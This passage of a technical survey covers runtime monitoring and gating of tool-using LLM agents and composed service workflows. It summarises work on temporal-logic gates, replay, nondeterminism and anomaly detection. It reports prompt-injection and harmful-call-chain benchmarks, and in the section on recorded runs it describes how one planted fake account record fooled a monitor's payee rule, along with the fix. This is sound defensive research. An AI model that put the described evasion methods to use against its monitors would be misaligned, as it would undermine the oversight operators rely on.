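Run-time monitoring of composed services is older than language models. In *Smart Monitors for Composed Services*, Baresi, Ghezzi and Guinea (2004) checked running BPEL compositions against preconditions and postconditions. They expected services to join and leave unpredictably, so nobody could check in advance whether the service behind a call met its contract. Their monitors were also services, linked into the composition. But a contract on a single call does not constrain the order of several calls.

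Simmonds, Gan and colleagues at the University of Toronto and IBM added rules about order in *Runtime Monitoring of Web Service Conversations* (2008). Developers could draw a required or forbidden exchange of messages as a sequence diagram, a standard diagram in software design, and the tool turned it into an automaton. One rule, for IBM's sample software for loan applications, was that nobody gets a loan without a credit check. The sample's credit service assigned scores at random, regardless of the applicant. A loan granted after such a check would still satisfy the rule, so the order of steps and the correctness of answers need separate tests.

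In *Monitoring and Recovery for Web Service Applications*, Simmonds, Ben-David and Chechik applied a later version of the framework to a travel workflow much like the one in this example. Their rule was that an employee may not book both an expensive flight and a limousine, and the automaton reaches its error state whichever is booked first. Their tool also looks in the BPEL program for steps that may run in parallel and suggests automata that accept those steps in either order, which removes one cause of false alarms.

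The earlier version only observed events. Simmonds and colleagues found this inadequate for recovery, because nobody can reverse the end of a process, and a forbidden booking, once made, would have to be undone. The new version therefore holds back any event that would end the process or break a rule. If it finds a violation, it proposes plans such as cancelling the limousine and booking a car, or cancelling the flight and looking for a cheaper one, and the user picks one. The tool finds these plans by searching a model of the whole program, including its compensations (the actions that undo earlier steps). The same kind of search could work on fixed code written by a composer. When a language model picks each step during the run, there is no complete program to search, but the automata still work because they need only the events.

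### Steps that run in parallel

So far the monitor has received all events in a single order. If the steps run on several machines, messages take time to arrive, and a merged log can misrepresent what information had reached each step. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, gives an example in which one agent tests a patch to a program and another, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The tests pass, and the committer receives the result. A further test then fails, but the committer decides before the message about the failure arrives.

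A log sorted by sending time shows a pass, a failure and a merge, in that order. The committer could not have received the failure report before it merged, although the log's order makes it look as if the committer ignored the report. A central monitor could have stopped the merge only if it had received the report sooner than the committer did.

When a step makes a decision, it can know about its own earlier events and about any event from which a chain of messages has reached it. Bollig calls these events causally visible. In Causal Past Logic, a decision can depend on the latest visible event of another participant. The committer's condition on the tests is:

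@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)

The symbol @TestRunner means "at the latest visible event of the test agent", and S means "since". The condition is true if the test agent reported a pass and, as far as the committer can see, has not reported a failure or started a new round of tests since then. A second condition requires the result to be for the version about to be merged.

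To evaluate such conditions, each participant keeps a vector clock, a list with its latest event count for every participant. It attaches this list and the latest relevant values to each message it sends. The receiver compares the received list with its own, entry by entry, and keeps the newer information. Suppose the person approving the trip grants approval and sends a message (events 1 and 2), then withdraws the approval and sends another (events 3 and 4). If the second message arrives first, the payment step records "withdrawn" with a count of 4. When the first message arrives with a count of 2, the payment step keeps "withdrawn", whereas a step that used the last message to arrive would make the payment.

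Bollig proved that this method always gives the value that the logic defines, and checked the proof in Lean. The overhead is small when there are few participants. In the code-review example, which has four participants, the monitor took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 KB to each message. In a separate test, increasing the number of participants from 2 to 32 raised the added data from 1.1 KB to 17.0 KB.

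The method has limits in a composed workflow. The committer in the example follows its rule correctly and still merges a faulty patch. To prevent that, the committer would have to ask the test agent for a final answer and wait for it. Every participant must also attach its vector clock. An outside airline or hotel service will not do this, so the method suits the parts of a workflow that the organisation runs itself. A Byzantine participant could also attach false counts.

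### Gates for agents that choose their own steps

When a model chooses its calls one at a time, a gate can reject a bad call and let the model try another. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a gate, called Agent-C. Developers write rules about what must come before or after a call, and the rules can refer to arguments, earlier replies and data held by the tools. For example, an agent may read an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer by email, and only if the order belongs to that customer.

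When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The solver checks whether the run could continue in a way that meets every rule. If it could not, Agent-C discards the call. With models whose weights are public, Agent-C can step back to the start of the call and have the model write a different one. With commercial models, it has to prompt the model again from the beginning. A call goes through only if the solver finds it acceptable, so Agent-C also blocks the call if the solver runs out of time. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C checks for unfulfilled "after" rules and marks the run as an error if it finds any.

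Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The table gives the percentage of runs that followed every rule, and the percentage that followed every rule and also completed the task.

| Model and setting | Followed the rules, without → with Agent-C | Also completed the task, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 |
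| GPT-5, shop | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7 → 100 | 25.5 → 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 → 100 | 17.3 → 35.8 |

The 100% scores follow almost directly from the design, because the gate blocks any call that breaks its rules. They do not show that the rules capture the written policy. The completion figures are more informative, because they show that blocking calls did not stop the agents from doing their work and that the weakest model gained most. In a further 17 shop tasks, a simulated customer tried to get something the policy forbids, such as another customer's details. Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29.4% of these tasks without the gate and in none with it. Much stronger models now exist, and they may break fewer rules without a gate.

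Agent-C raised Qwen3-32B's average time on an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds. Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. Outside services can break this assumption, for example by adding a supplier to a blocklist between the check and the payment.

ContrAgent does not use a solver during the run. It keeps track of what remains of each formula after each event, much as an automaton keeps track of its current state. Each contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee that the agent keeps refunds within the authorised limit. If the assumption fails, ContrAgent's report attributes the problem to the environment, which helps an operator tell a service fault from a mistake by the agent.

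Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent in live runs on SOPBench, which covers written procedures in seven customer-service domains. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 40 tasks in each domain, some permitted by the procedures and some forbidden. The last column gives the median extra time per task.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 91% | 32% | none |
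| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of the forbidden tasks, while the prompt blocked only 45%. The share of permitted tasks completed under ContrAgent fell to 68%, because the gate cannot make the model more capable.

Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models. ContrAgent wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe runs for 19 of the models, and at most 4.5% for the other four. It caught between 55% and 100% of the unsafe runs, depending on the model. When the researchers corrected its reading of the most influential event, overall detection rose only from 75.1% to 75.4%. They concluded that most misses came from gaps in the contracts rather than misread events.

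A violation count also depends on which rules it includes. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of the tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but for every one of those tasks, at least one attempt broke a rule. Nearly all of its successful runs broke the rule against sending the user text and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, Claude 3.7 completed 59%, 26% and 19% of the tasks in the three domains four times without a violation. A company would probably care much more about a payment without approval than about a violation of this rule, so a monitor should report the two separately.

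### What recorded runs leave out

Replaying old runs takes little effort, but it can test a monitor only if the records contain the events that the monitor's rules refer to. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed runs from two collections of attacks. In AgentDojo, the attacker hides instructions in the emails and web pages that an agent reads. In STAC, a chain of harmless-looking calls ends in a harmful one. Five general rules required approval before deletions, switching off protections, payments, sending data out, and changing device settings.

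The monitor flagged 70.1% of the GPT-4o runs in which an AgentDojo attack succeeded (1,354 of 1,931), but also 29.3% of runs without any attack (36 of 123). On STAC, it flagged the final harmful call in 71.8% of chains (347 of 483). Three other monitoring programs, independently built or verified, agreed with the researchers' own on all 347, so the result does not depend on which of these programs is used.

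The false alarms arise largely because the records lack approvals. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an explicit approval, and only six of the STAC chains did. Without approvals in the trace, the rule "no payment without earlier approval" flags every payment. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the monitor flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the legitimate runs. Ferrando's gate, which received only the MCP events, failed in the same way. Better logging could not have fixed the problem in AgentDojo, because the user writes one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, where the customer and the agent talk throughout, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contained explicit permission before the agent changed any data. None of the attack records had timestamps, so nobody could use them to test a rule such as "approved within the last 24 hours".

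In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired only at that call. In the second group, an observer would raise the alarm too late to prevent the call, but a gate could still block it. Kekatos and colleagues did not rerun the agents, so they could not see how an agent would respond to a blocked call.

More specific rules worked better where the records allowed them. One rule for the banking runs flagged a transfer only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every unapproved payment, this rule reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of legitimate runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. An attacker can, however, write into the data that the monitor trusts. When the researchers planted one line that looked like an account record, the payee passed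 as known in 94% of the runs that the rule had flagged. They closed this gap by accepting a payee as known only if the name appeared in the reply to a lookup made by the agent itself. After this change, none of the planted lines worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. The fix does not help if the service that answers the lookup is dishonest.

Rules work much better when they fit the task closely. Kekatos et al. and Xiao et al. both used R-Judge, a set of 571 labelled records of agent behaviour. The five general rules caught 23.6% of the unsafe records and wrongly flagged 16.3% of the safe ones. ContrAgent caught 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of its alarms were correct. Its contracts came from R-Judge's own list of risks, so this result is probably close to the best that rules written for a known set of risks can do.

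Kekatos and colleagues propose that future records include twelve fields for each event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval number, session number, state before, state after, and how far the source can be trusted. They argue that the harness has all of these when it makes a call. That is true of a benchmark's simulated tools, whose data the harness can read directly. But when the trip workflow books a real hotel room, the "state after" is only what the hotel service reports.

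## Telling ordinary variation from a fault

Nondeterministic services are only one reason two healthy runs of the trip workflow can differ. If the workflow calls the flight and hotel services in parallel, for instance, either reply may arrive first. A monitor that compares each run with a recorded one will raise an alarm over every such difference. But if engineers loosen the comparison until the alarms stop, the monitor may also miss a booking for the wrong night. Engineers therefore have to decide which properties must stay the same for each source of variation.

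### Where variation enters

| Source of variation | Hold fixed | Let vary |
|---|---|---|
| A service with several legitimate answers | Dates, currency, format and other contract terms | Which rooms are on offer, and their prices within the budget |
| A model step inside the workflow | The action, and any argument with consequences, such as an amount or a payee | Wording and search phrases |
| Steps that run in parallel | Orders that the data or a policy requires | The order of independent calls and replies |
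| A silent update of a model or an API | The contracts and the usual failure rate | Wording, and response times within the limit |
| Regeneration of the workflow from the same request | Required steps and the rules on their order | Names, descriptions and the grouping of steps |

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much model steps vary by giving six models the same 19 tasks ten times each. The tools were simulated and always gave the same answer to the same call, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tool names scored 0.87 and the arguments 0.69. The final texts matched in under 5% of comparisons. When a model used much the same sequence of tools across its runs of a task, 90.2% of those runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when the sequence varied more. Variation in the arguments did not predict errors.

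Yagubyan concludes that varying arguments are harmless. That is probably true of a search for "Alice" or "alice", but a different argument can also turn a payment of 600 EUR into one of 6,000 EUR. Yagubyan also suggests comparing only the first two calls with a reference run, because 60% of the first differences appeared there. However, most of the tasks needed only a few calls, and in the trip workflow a mistake with the hotel would come after the first two calls. The models in the study are now old, and current ones may vary less.

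The outcome usually matters more than the steps taken to reach it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an agent that approves the same refund request in three attempts out of five and denies it in the other two, although no policy could make both answers right. The paper suggests that when an agent has good reasons to vary its steps, that variation should be used only as a diagnostic.

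For steps that run in parallel, the monitor has to distinguish accidental orderings from required ones. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) counts one call as dependent on another only if it uses a value that could have come from nowhere else. On 15,775 known dependencies in travel-planning dialogues, this rule found 94.3% of them, and 92.8% of those it reported were real. Its F1 score was about 0.94, compared with 0.71 for assuming that each call depends on the one before it. *TraceCompiler* also uses arguments to interpret repeated calls. If the arguments change until a call succeeds, it treats the earlier calls as retries, and if a page number goes up by one each time, it treats the calls as a loop. But an approval may pass no value to the payment that follows it. The dependency rule would then treat the two as independent, so the monitor has to get their order from the policy.

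### Services with several possible replies

*Composition of Nondeterministic and Stochastic Services for LTLf Task Specifications* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Silo, 2023) treats each service as a state machine with a starting state and a set of final states in which it may stop. For each state σ and call a, δ(σ, a) is the set of states that the service may move to next. If this set has more than one member, the service is nondeterministic, and the caller cannot choose which of those states it moves to.

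The orchestrator chooses each call and the service that receives it, based on the states the services have been in so far. It meets the goal if, in every possible run, the calls eventually satisfy a temporal formula and leave every service in a final state.

Suppose a hotel service has two ordinary states, Idle and On hold, and an error state that it can never leave. It starts in Idle, which is also its only final state. The goal is to call "book" exactly once and finish in Idle.

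| Current state | After "book" | After "accept" |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Idle (room booked at once) or On hold | Error |
| On hold | Error | Idle (room booked) |

No fixed sequence of calls always works. "Book" alone fails if the hotel puts the room on hold, because nobody accepts it. "Book, accept" fails if the hotel books the room at once, because there is nothing to accept. A strategy of reading the reply to "book" and sending "accept" only if the room is on hold works in both cases.

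De Giacomo and colleagues find such strategies by working backwards from success. Let W₀ be the situations in which the goal has already been met. Each further step adds the situations from which one well-chosen call is enough, whatever the service does:

Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ ∪ {s : some call from s can lead only to situations in Wₖ}

In the example, W₀ contains "booked once, Idle". W₁ adds "booked once, On hold", because "accept" leads from there only to W₀. W₂ adds the start, because both possible results of "book" are in W₁. The workflow can therefore always finish within two calls. This method's running time can grow exponentially with the number of services.

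In the stochastic version, each possible next state has a probability. Suppose the hotel puts 25% of bookings on hold, and 20% of the holds lapse before the workflow can accept them. No strategy can guarantee success. The strategy above succeeds with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.95, while "book" alone succeeds with probability 0.75 and "book, accept" with probability 0.20. De Giacomo and colleagues look for the highest probability of success and use cost only to break ties, so they would choose a 96% chance of success over a 95% chance even at ten times the cost, which an organisation might not want to pay.

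A monitor can treat δ(σ, a) as the set of acceptable replies. "On hold" is in the set for "book", so the workflow should take another branch and the monitor should not raise an alarm. The monitor should raise an alarm if the hotel replies "on the waiting list", which is not in the set. If that reply turns out to be legitimate but undocumented, somebody should add it to the model. The method assumes that the orchestrator knows the service's real state, but a real caller has only the reply. A false "booked" therefore passes because it is in the set. Every "on hold" reply also passes, even if the share of holds rises from 25% to 80%. To detect that change, the monitor has to count replies over many runs.

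### Recording and replaying a run

An engineer may want to reproduce a failed run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, which calls the services again, from a controlled replay, which supplies fixed answers. If a live rerun goes differently from the original run, the cause may be the workflow or the services. A live rerun of the trip workflow would also pay for another hotel room.

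A controlled replay needs a record of everything the workflow's own code could not have computed, including every service reply and error, every model reply, and any use of the clock or random numbers. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a log that stores the messages, settings, tool descriptions and response for each model call, and the name, arguments, returned value and any error for each tool call. The log also links each call to saved versions of the files the agent was working on.

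During the replay, the harness must match each new request with the right stored reply. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) finds the reply using a hash, a short code computed from the full request. The hash alone cannot distinguish identical requests that got different replies, as when a workflow checks twice whether a room is free. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking the request's position in the run as well as its content, and stops the replay if a request does not match. A replay needs some rule for unmatched requests, because a changed workflow may send a request that is not in the log.

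Luan and colleagues tested replay on 536 failed runs of agent teams doing web tasks. They replayed each run up to a chosen point and let it continue live from there. This reproduced the original failure 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.0% for complete reruns. Some misses are to be expected, because everything after the chosen point could still vary. Replay also makes it easier to test a repair, because if an engineer changes a prompt and reruns the whole workflow, a success may be due to the change or to ordinary variation.

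### Why temperature zero is not enough

Luan and colleagues ran all of these tests at temperature zero, which many engineers expect to make a model's output repeatable. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every possible next token. At higher temperatures, the software picks at random, favouring tokens with high scores. At temperature zero, it always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should give the same text.

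*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains why a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even when it always picks the highest-scoring token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it divides up the sums. The scores for one user's prompt therefore shift slightly with the number of other requests. If two tokens are almost tied, this shift can change which one the model picks, and all the later text depends on that choice. An older explanation was that parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order, but the calculations that produce a model's output normally avoid that problem.

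The lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab changed the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a later method, LLM-42, that adds work roughly in proportion to the share of requests that need exact repetition.

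Only the server's operator can make these changes. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that some hosted models may not accept a temperature setting. A hosted model may also change between runs, so *NovaFabric* (2026) treats sending the same prompt a month later as a new experiment. For most organisations, the reliable way to reproduce a model's reply is to store it.

### When failures are too frequent to be chance

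The trip strategy with a success probability of 0.95 fails in 5% of healthy runs, so one failure tells the operator little. In 20 runs, the average number of failures is one. If the runs are independent, the probability of five or more is:

P(X ≥ 5) = 1 − Σᵢ₌₀⁴ C(20, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95²⁰⁻ⁱ ≈ 0.0026

C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 20 runs fail. Five failures would be good evidence of a fault if the batch of 20 runs was chosen in advance.

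The figure does not apply if the monitor checks the latest 20 runs after every run. Over 1,000 runs it makes 981 checks, and a healthy workflow can fail any of them by chance, so the probability of at least one false alarm rises to about 36%.

A sequential test allows for repeated checking. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses, for example that the failure rate is still 5% or that it has risen to 20%. The score starts at zero and changes after each run:

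- a failure adds ln(0.20 / 0.05) ≈ 1.39
- a success adds ln(0.80 / 0.95) ≈ −0.17

To keep false alarms near 1% and missed faults near 10%, the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches ln(0.90 / 0.01) ≈ 4.50 and accepts the workflow as healthy when the score falls to ln(0.10 / 0.99) ≈ −2.29. Otherwise it waits for another run. The monitor raises an alarm if the first four runs fail and accepts the workflow if the first 14 succeed. If every fourth run fails, the score after 20 runs is about 4.35, just below the alarm threshold. The same five failures would have set off the simpler test, so the sequential test needs slightly more evidence but raises fewer false alarms.

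*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses this test to check whether a change has made an agent worse. A fixed-size test needs about 100 runs to detect a drop of ten percentage points. The sequential version needed 78% fewer runs in the paper's experiments, a useful saving when a complex run can cost $5 to $15.

The test suits a question with a definite starting point, such as whether a workflow still works after an update. Restarting it after every healthy result would let false alarms build up again, because each new test has its own 1% chance of one. Detecting faults that begin at an unknown time requires methods that accumulate deviations from healthy behaviour. All these calculations also assume that runs are independent, so they would overstate the evidence from five failures during one ten-minute outage, which should count as closer to one failure than to five.

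### Comparing a regenerated workflow with the approved one

Asking the composer for the same workflow twice may produce different programs. Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem at Microsoft while running LLexus, which turns troubleshooting guides into workflows that engineers review and then reuse. In *WORKFLOWPERTURB*, they examined whether a similarity score could distinguish a harmless rewrite from a damaged workflow.

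They took 4,973 reference workflows and had models delete, merge or reword 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps, producing 44,757 variants. They scored each variant against its original using three metrics, and also used GPT-4o as a judge. Graph F1 compares the steps and their connections, BLEU counts shared sequences of words, and BERTScore estimates similarity of meaning. The table gives some of the average scores.

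| Measure | 10% deleted | 30% deleted | 50% deleted | 50% reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph F1 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| BLEU | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| BERTScore | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.99 |

Rewording doesn't change a workflow's meaning, so the last column should have the highest scores. But all three automatic measures give a workflow with half its steps reworded a lower average score than one with 10% of its steps missing. BERTScore also penalises losing half the steps less than losing 30%, because it was set to compare only as many steps as the shorter workflow has. Only the judge, though an old model, scores rewording as harmless.

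Kanda and colleagues suggest flagging a workflow for missing steps if its structural score falls below 0.75. This threshold missed 41.6% of the variants with 30% of their steps deleted, and wrongly flagged 21.5% of those with half their steps reworded. It flagged only 2.9% of the variants with 10% deleted. Removing the approval step from a ten-step workflow is a 10% deletion, so the threshold would probably miss it, whereas a rule that requires approval before payment would catch it. The study covers mostly short household and how-to tasks, and nobody ran the workflows. It also leaves out reordered steps and wrong tools. A similarity score may help an engineer decide which workflows to review first, but it is a poor basis for approving one.

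### Testing a model update before adopting it

A model that the workflow calls may change even if nobody regenerates the workflow. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. The paper proposes that organisations write down what their application needs from a model, group the tests by type of risk, and adopt an update only if it passes in every group. This prevents an improvement in one group from hiding a failure in another. In the paper's example of a coding assistant, more than 95% of the database code must pass its tests, all JSON output must have the right format, and no code may fail the security tests.

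Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Database and login code stayed stable across models, but structured output often changed. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra data. Sonnet 4 also wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suggest an unannounced update as the cause, but with so few runs it could equally be ordinary variation. Even if all five runs succeed, the failure rate could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the organisation would need about 300 runs without a failure.

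Recorded runs can reduce the cost of testing the new model. An engineer can give it the stored replies from earlier trips and check, without booking anything, whether it still asks for approval, chooses the right dates and stays within the budget. If the model makes a call that has no stored reply, the engineer needs a simulated service or a test account for that case.

These checks can block an update only if the organisation decides when to adopt it, for example by requesting a fixed version of the model. If a provider changes a hosted model without notice, the workflow starts using the new version before the organisation can test it. The organisation can still run the checks on a schedule and switch to a fallback if they fail, though the workflow may have made some bad bookings by then.

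## Detecting departures by comparison with healthy runs

Some monitors learn a workflow's normal behavior from records of healthy runs, without written rules, and raise an alarm when a run looks different. They can raise false alarms on healthy but unusual runs and miss faulty runs that look normal.

### From recorded steps to an alarm

Sunny Dubey's *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* describes a monitor of this kind for agents that call tools. After each step, the monitor turns what happened into 43 numbers. Thirty-two form a fingerprint of the step's text, including any tool result, computed from the text's three-character sequences. Four summarise how uncertain the model was about the tokens it wrote. The other seven record the type of action, the time it took, the length of the output and whether there was an error.

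A small neural network then predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far. It is an echo-state network, whose internal connections are random and never change. Training uses only healthy runs and adjusts only the final layer. It takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a GRU, a common type of network in which training adjusts every connection.

When the next step arrives, the monitor compares it with the prediction. It divides each error by the usual size of that error in healthy runs, squares the results and keeps the largest. The result is the step's surprise, which the monitor averages over several networks. It does this separately for the text, the uncertainty and the action, because a change in the four uncertainty numbers could disappear in an average over all 43 numbers.

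A slow departure may never produce one large surprise, so the monitor adds up moderate ones. It uses CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a method that E. S. Page published in 1954:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ), with S₀ = 0

zₜ is the surprise at step t, rescaled so that healthy steps average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the allowance κ at every step keeps ordinary fluctuations from adding up. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, a long healthy stretch does not hide a later fault. This makes CUSUM, unlike Wald's test, suitable for faults that begin at an unknown time.

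Suppose κ is 0.5, the alarm threshold is 4, and something goes wrong at step 3:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zₜ | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Sₜ | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

The monitor raises the alarm at step 7. No single step has a surprise above 1.6, a value that roughly one healthy step in 20 would exceed if the surprises followed a bell curve. A monitor that checked each step alone could catch this run only by raising many false alarms. One odd step with a surprise of 3 would raise the sum to 2.5, and the sum would then fall back to zero over the next five average steps.

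The monitor also sets its threshold from healthy runs, so it needs no examples of failures. It takes runs that the network did not see in training and finds the highest sum that each run reached in any of the three groups. It then sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of these runs, such as 5%, exceed it.

### Which failures it catches

Dubey collected 2,823 runs from agents using Qwen2.5 (7B and 3B), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first three are small models, and all four are now old. Most of the failures were introduced deliberately. The table gives the share of failures detected in nine collections of runs with real tools, some of which lack certain failures.

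| Failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself | 48–100% |
| One tool error leads to others | 17–100%, and at least 55% in seven of the nine |
| The agent abruptly changes its goal | 66–86% in four of five |
| A reply contains malformed data | 5–50% |
| A tool returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

A loop or a series of errors changes what the agent does and how long it takes, but an agent that receives the wrong document may carry on as usual. Dubey therefore added nine measurements of the replies, such as whether a reply resembles the query and whether its JSON is valid. Detection of corrupted content rose from 27% to 58%. But if a hotel service returns 600 EUR when the real price is 700 EUR, both prices look normal, and Dubey concludes that such an error cannot be detected without an outside reference.

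CUSUM also needs time to accumulate evidence. Dubey compared the network with a simpler monitor that measures how far each step lies from the healthy average and has no memory. The network's detection rate was higher by 9 percentage points for failures that ended the run within three steps, and by 40 points for failures that left at least nine steps. In AFTraj-2K, a collection that other researchers built, 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the first mistake. With a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, the monitor caught 4.8% of these failed runs, about as many as random alarms would. The trip workflow has only eight events, so it would leave CUSUM little time.

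### When the model or the environment changes

The monitor's accuracy depends heavily on which model's runs it was fitted to. Dubey fitted it to runs by Qwen2.5 7B, then used it on Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks, tools and introduced faults. It flagged 75% of the healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.527. AUROC is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Refitting the monitor to healthy Llama runs raised its AUROC to 0.885. A monitor fitted to Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.794, so the method is not limited to small models.

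A silent update to a hosted model could therefore make the monitor useless. Refitting takes seconds, but it needs new runs that somebody has confirmed to be healthy. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) shows why the confirmation matters, using a monitor for robots that keeps adjusting its threshold while in service. When the monitor adjusted its threshold only after successful runs, it flagged 94.1% of failed runs and 8.2% of successful ones. When it adjusted after every run, the failures pushed the threshold up, and it flagged only 29.4% of failed runs.

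The environment can change too. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) studied this with programs that, much like composed workflows, are written by a model and then run without it. Codex with gpt-6.1-sol wrote most of them, and Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and five open models, including the fairly small Qwen3.8-27B and gemma-4-31B, wrote others. The researchers changed the conditions after deployment, for example by delaying an observation or altering the meaning of an API's response, and counted a program as failed if it kept less than half of its original score. A monitor compared the program's records with those of 20 normal runs. The table covers the Codex programs from the main tests.

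| Task | Failures missed | Alarms when the program still worked despite a change |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, an arcade game | 5% | 69% |
| Kangaroo, an arcade game | 18% | 58% |
| Adding and removing copies of a simulated service | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld, a daily report compiled from several APIs | 61% | 40% |

In a fifth task, a survival game, the monitor raised an alarm on 68% of days when nothing had changed. It rarely did so in the first three tasks, but there it could not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. AppWorld, which is the closest to the trip workflow, had by far the most missed failures. The changes there affected formats, identities and nested data, which the monitor did not record.

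A much simpler rule worked better when the program could observe its own results. It raised an alarm if the number of successes fell below half the usual number. In the first three tasks, it missed 7% to 9% of the failures and flagged at most 11% of the changed cases in which the program still worked. The rule could not be used in AppWorld because the program could not observe whether its report was correct.

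Healthy runs can also improve checks that somebody has written. One Seaquest program checked that its submarine's passenger count rose by one whenever the submarine reached a diver. When Cao and colleagues made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never failed even though rescues dropped to zero. Learning how often each check normally passes, as well as how often it fails, reduced missed failures in Seaquest from 52% to 15%. With the same settings, the method missed 11% to 20% of failures in other Codex programs but 48% in programs by the other six models. In the trip workflow, a postcondition on the hotel's reply cannot fail if the workflow never calls the hotel. If almost every healthy run included a hotel booking, a monitor that compares new runs with those can flag its absence.

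### Recomputing the result instead

In Dubey's tasks, agents had to work out a total from several tool results. Ordinary code can check this total without training by adding up the results the agent received and comparing the sum with the total the agent reported. The table compares this check with the learned monitor on the same runs.

| Method | Failures detected | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
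| Learned monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| Recomputed total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputed total, plus a check that every required call was made | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so the results here probably overstate how well they work. On 120 later runs, with the code unchanged, recomputing the total caught 54% of failures and the two checks together caught 93%, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. Across both sets, there were no false alarms in 127 healthy runs, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 2.4%. Without any adjustment, the checks also caught all 110 failures on Llama 3.1 8B and flagged none of the 10 healthy runs.

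These checks are written properties, like the trip budget. If someone can say what the result must equal and which calls a run must contain, a few lines of code will probably beat a learned monitor. But the checks depend on the replies being true. If the hotel service reports the wrong price, the recomputed total will be wrong in the same way.

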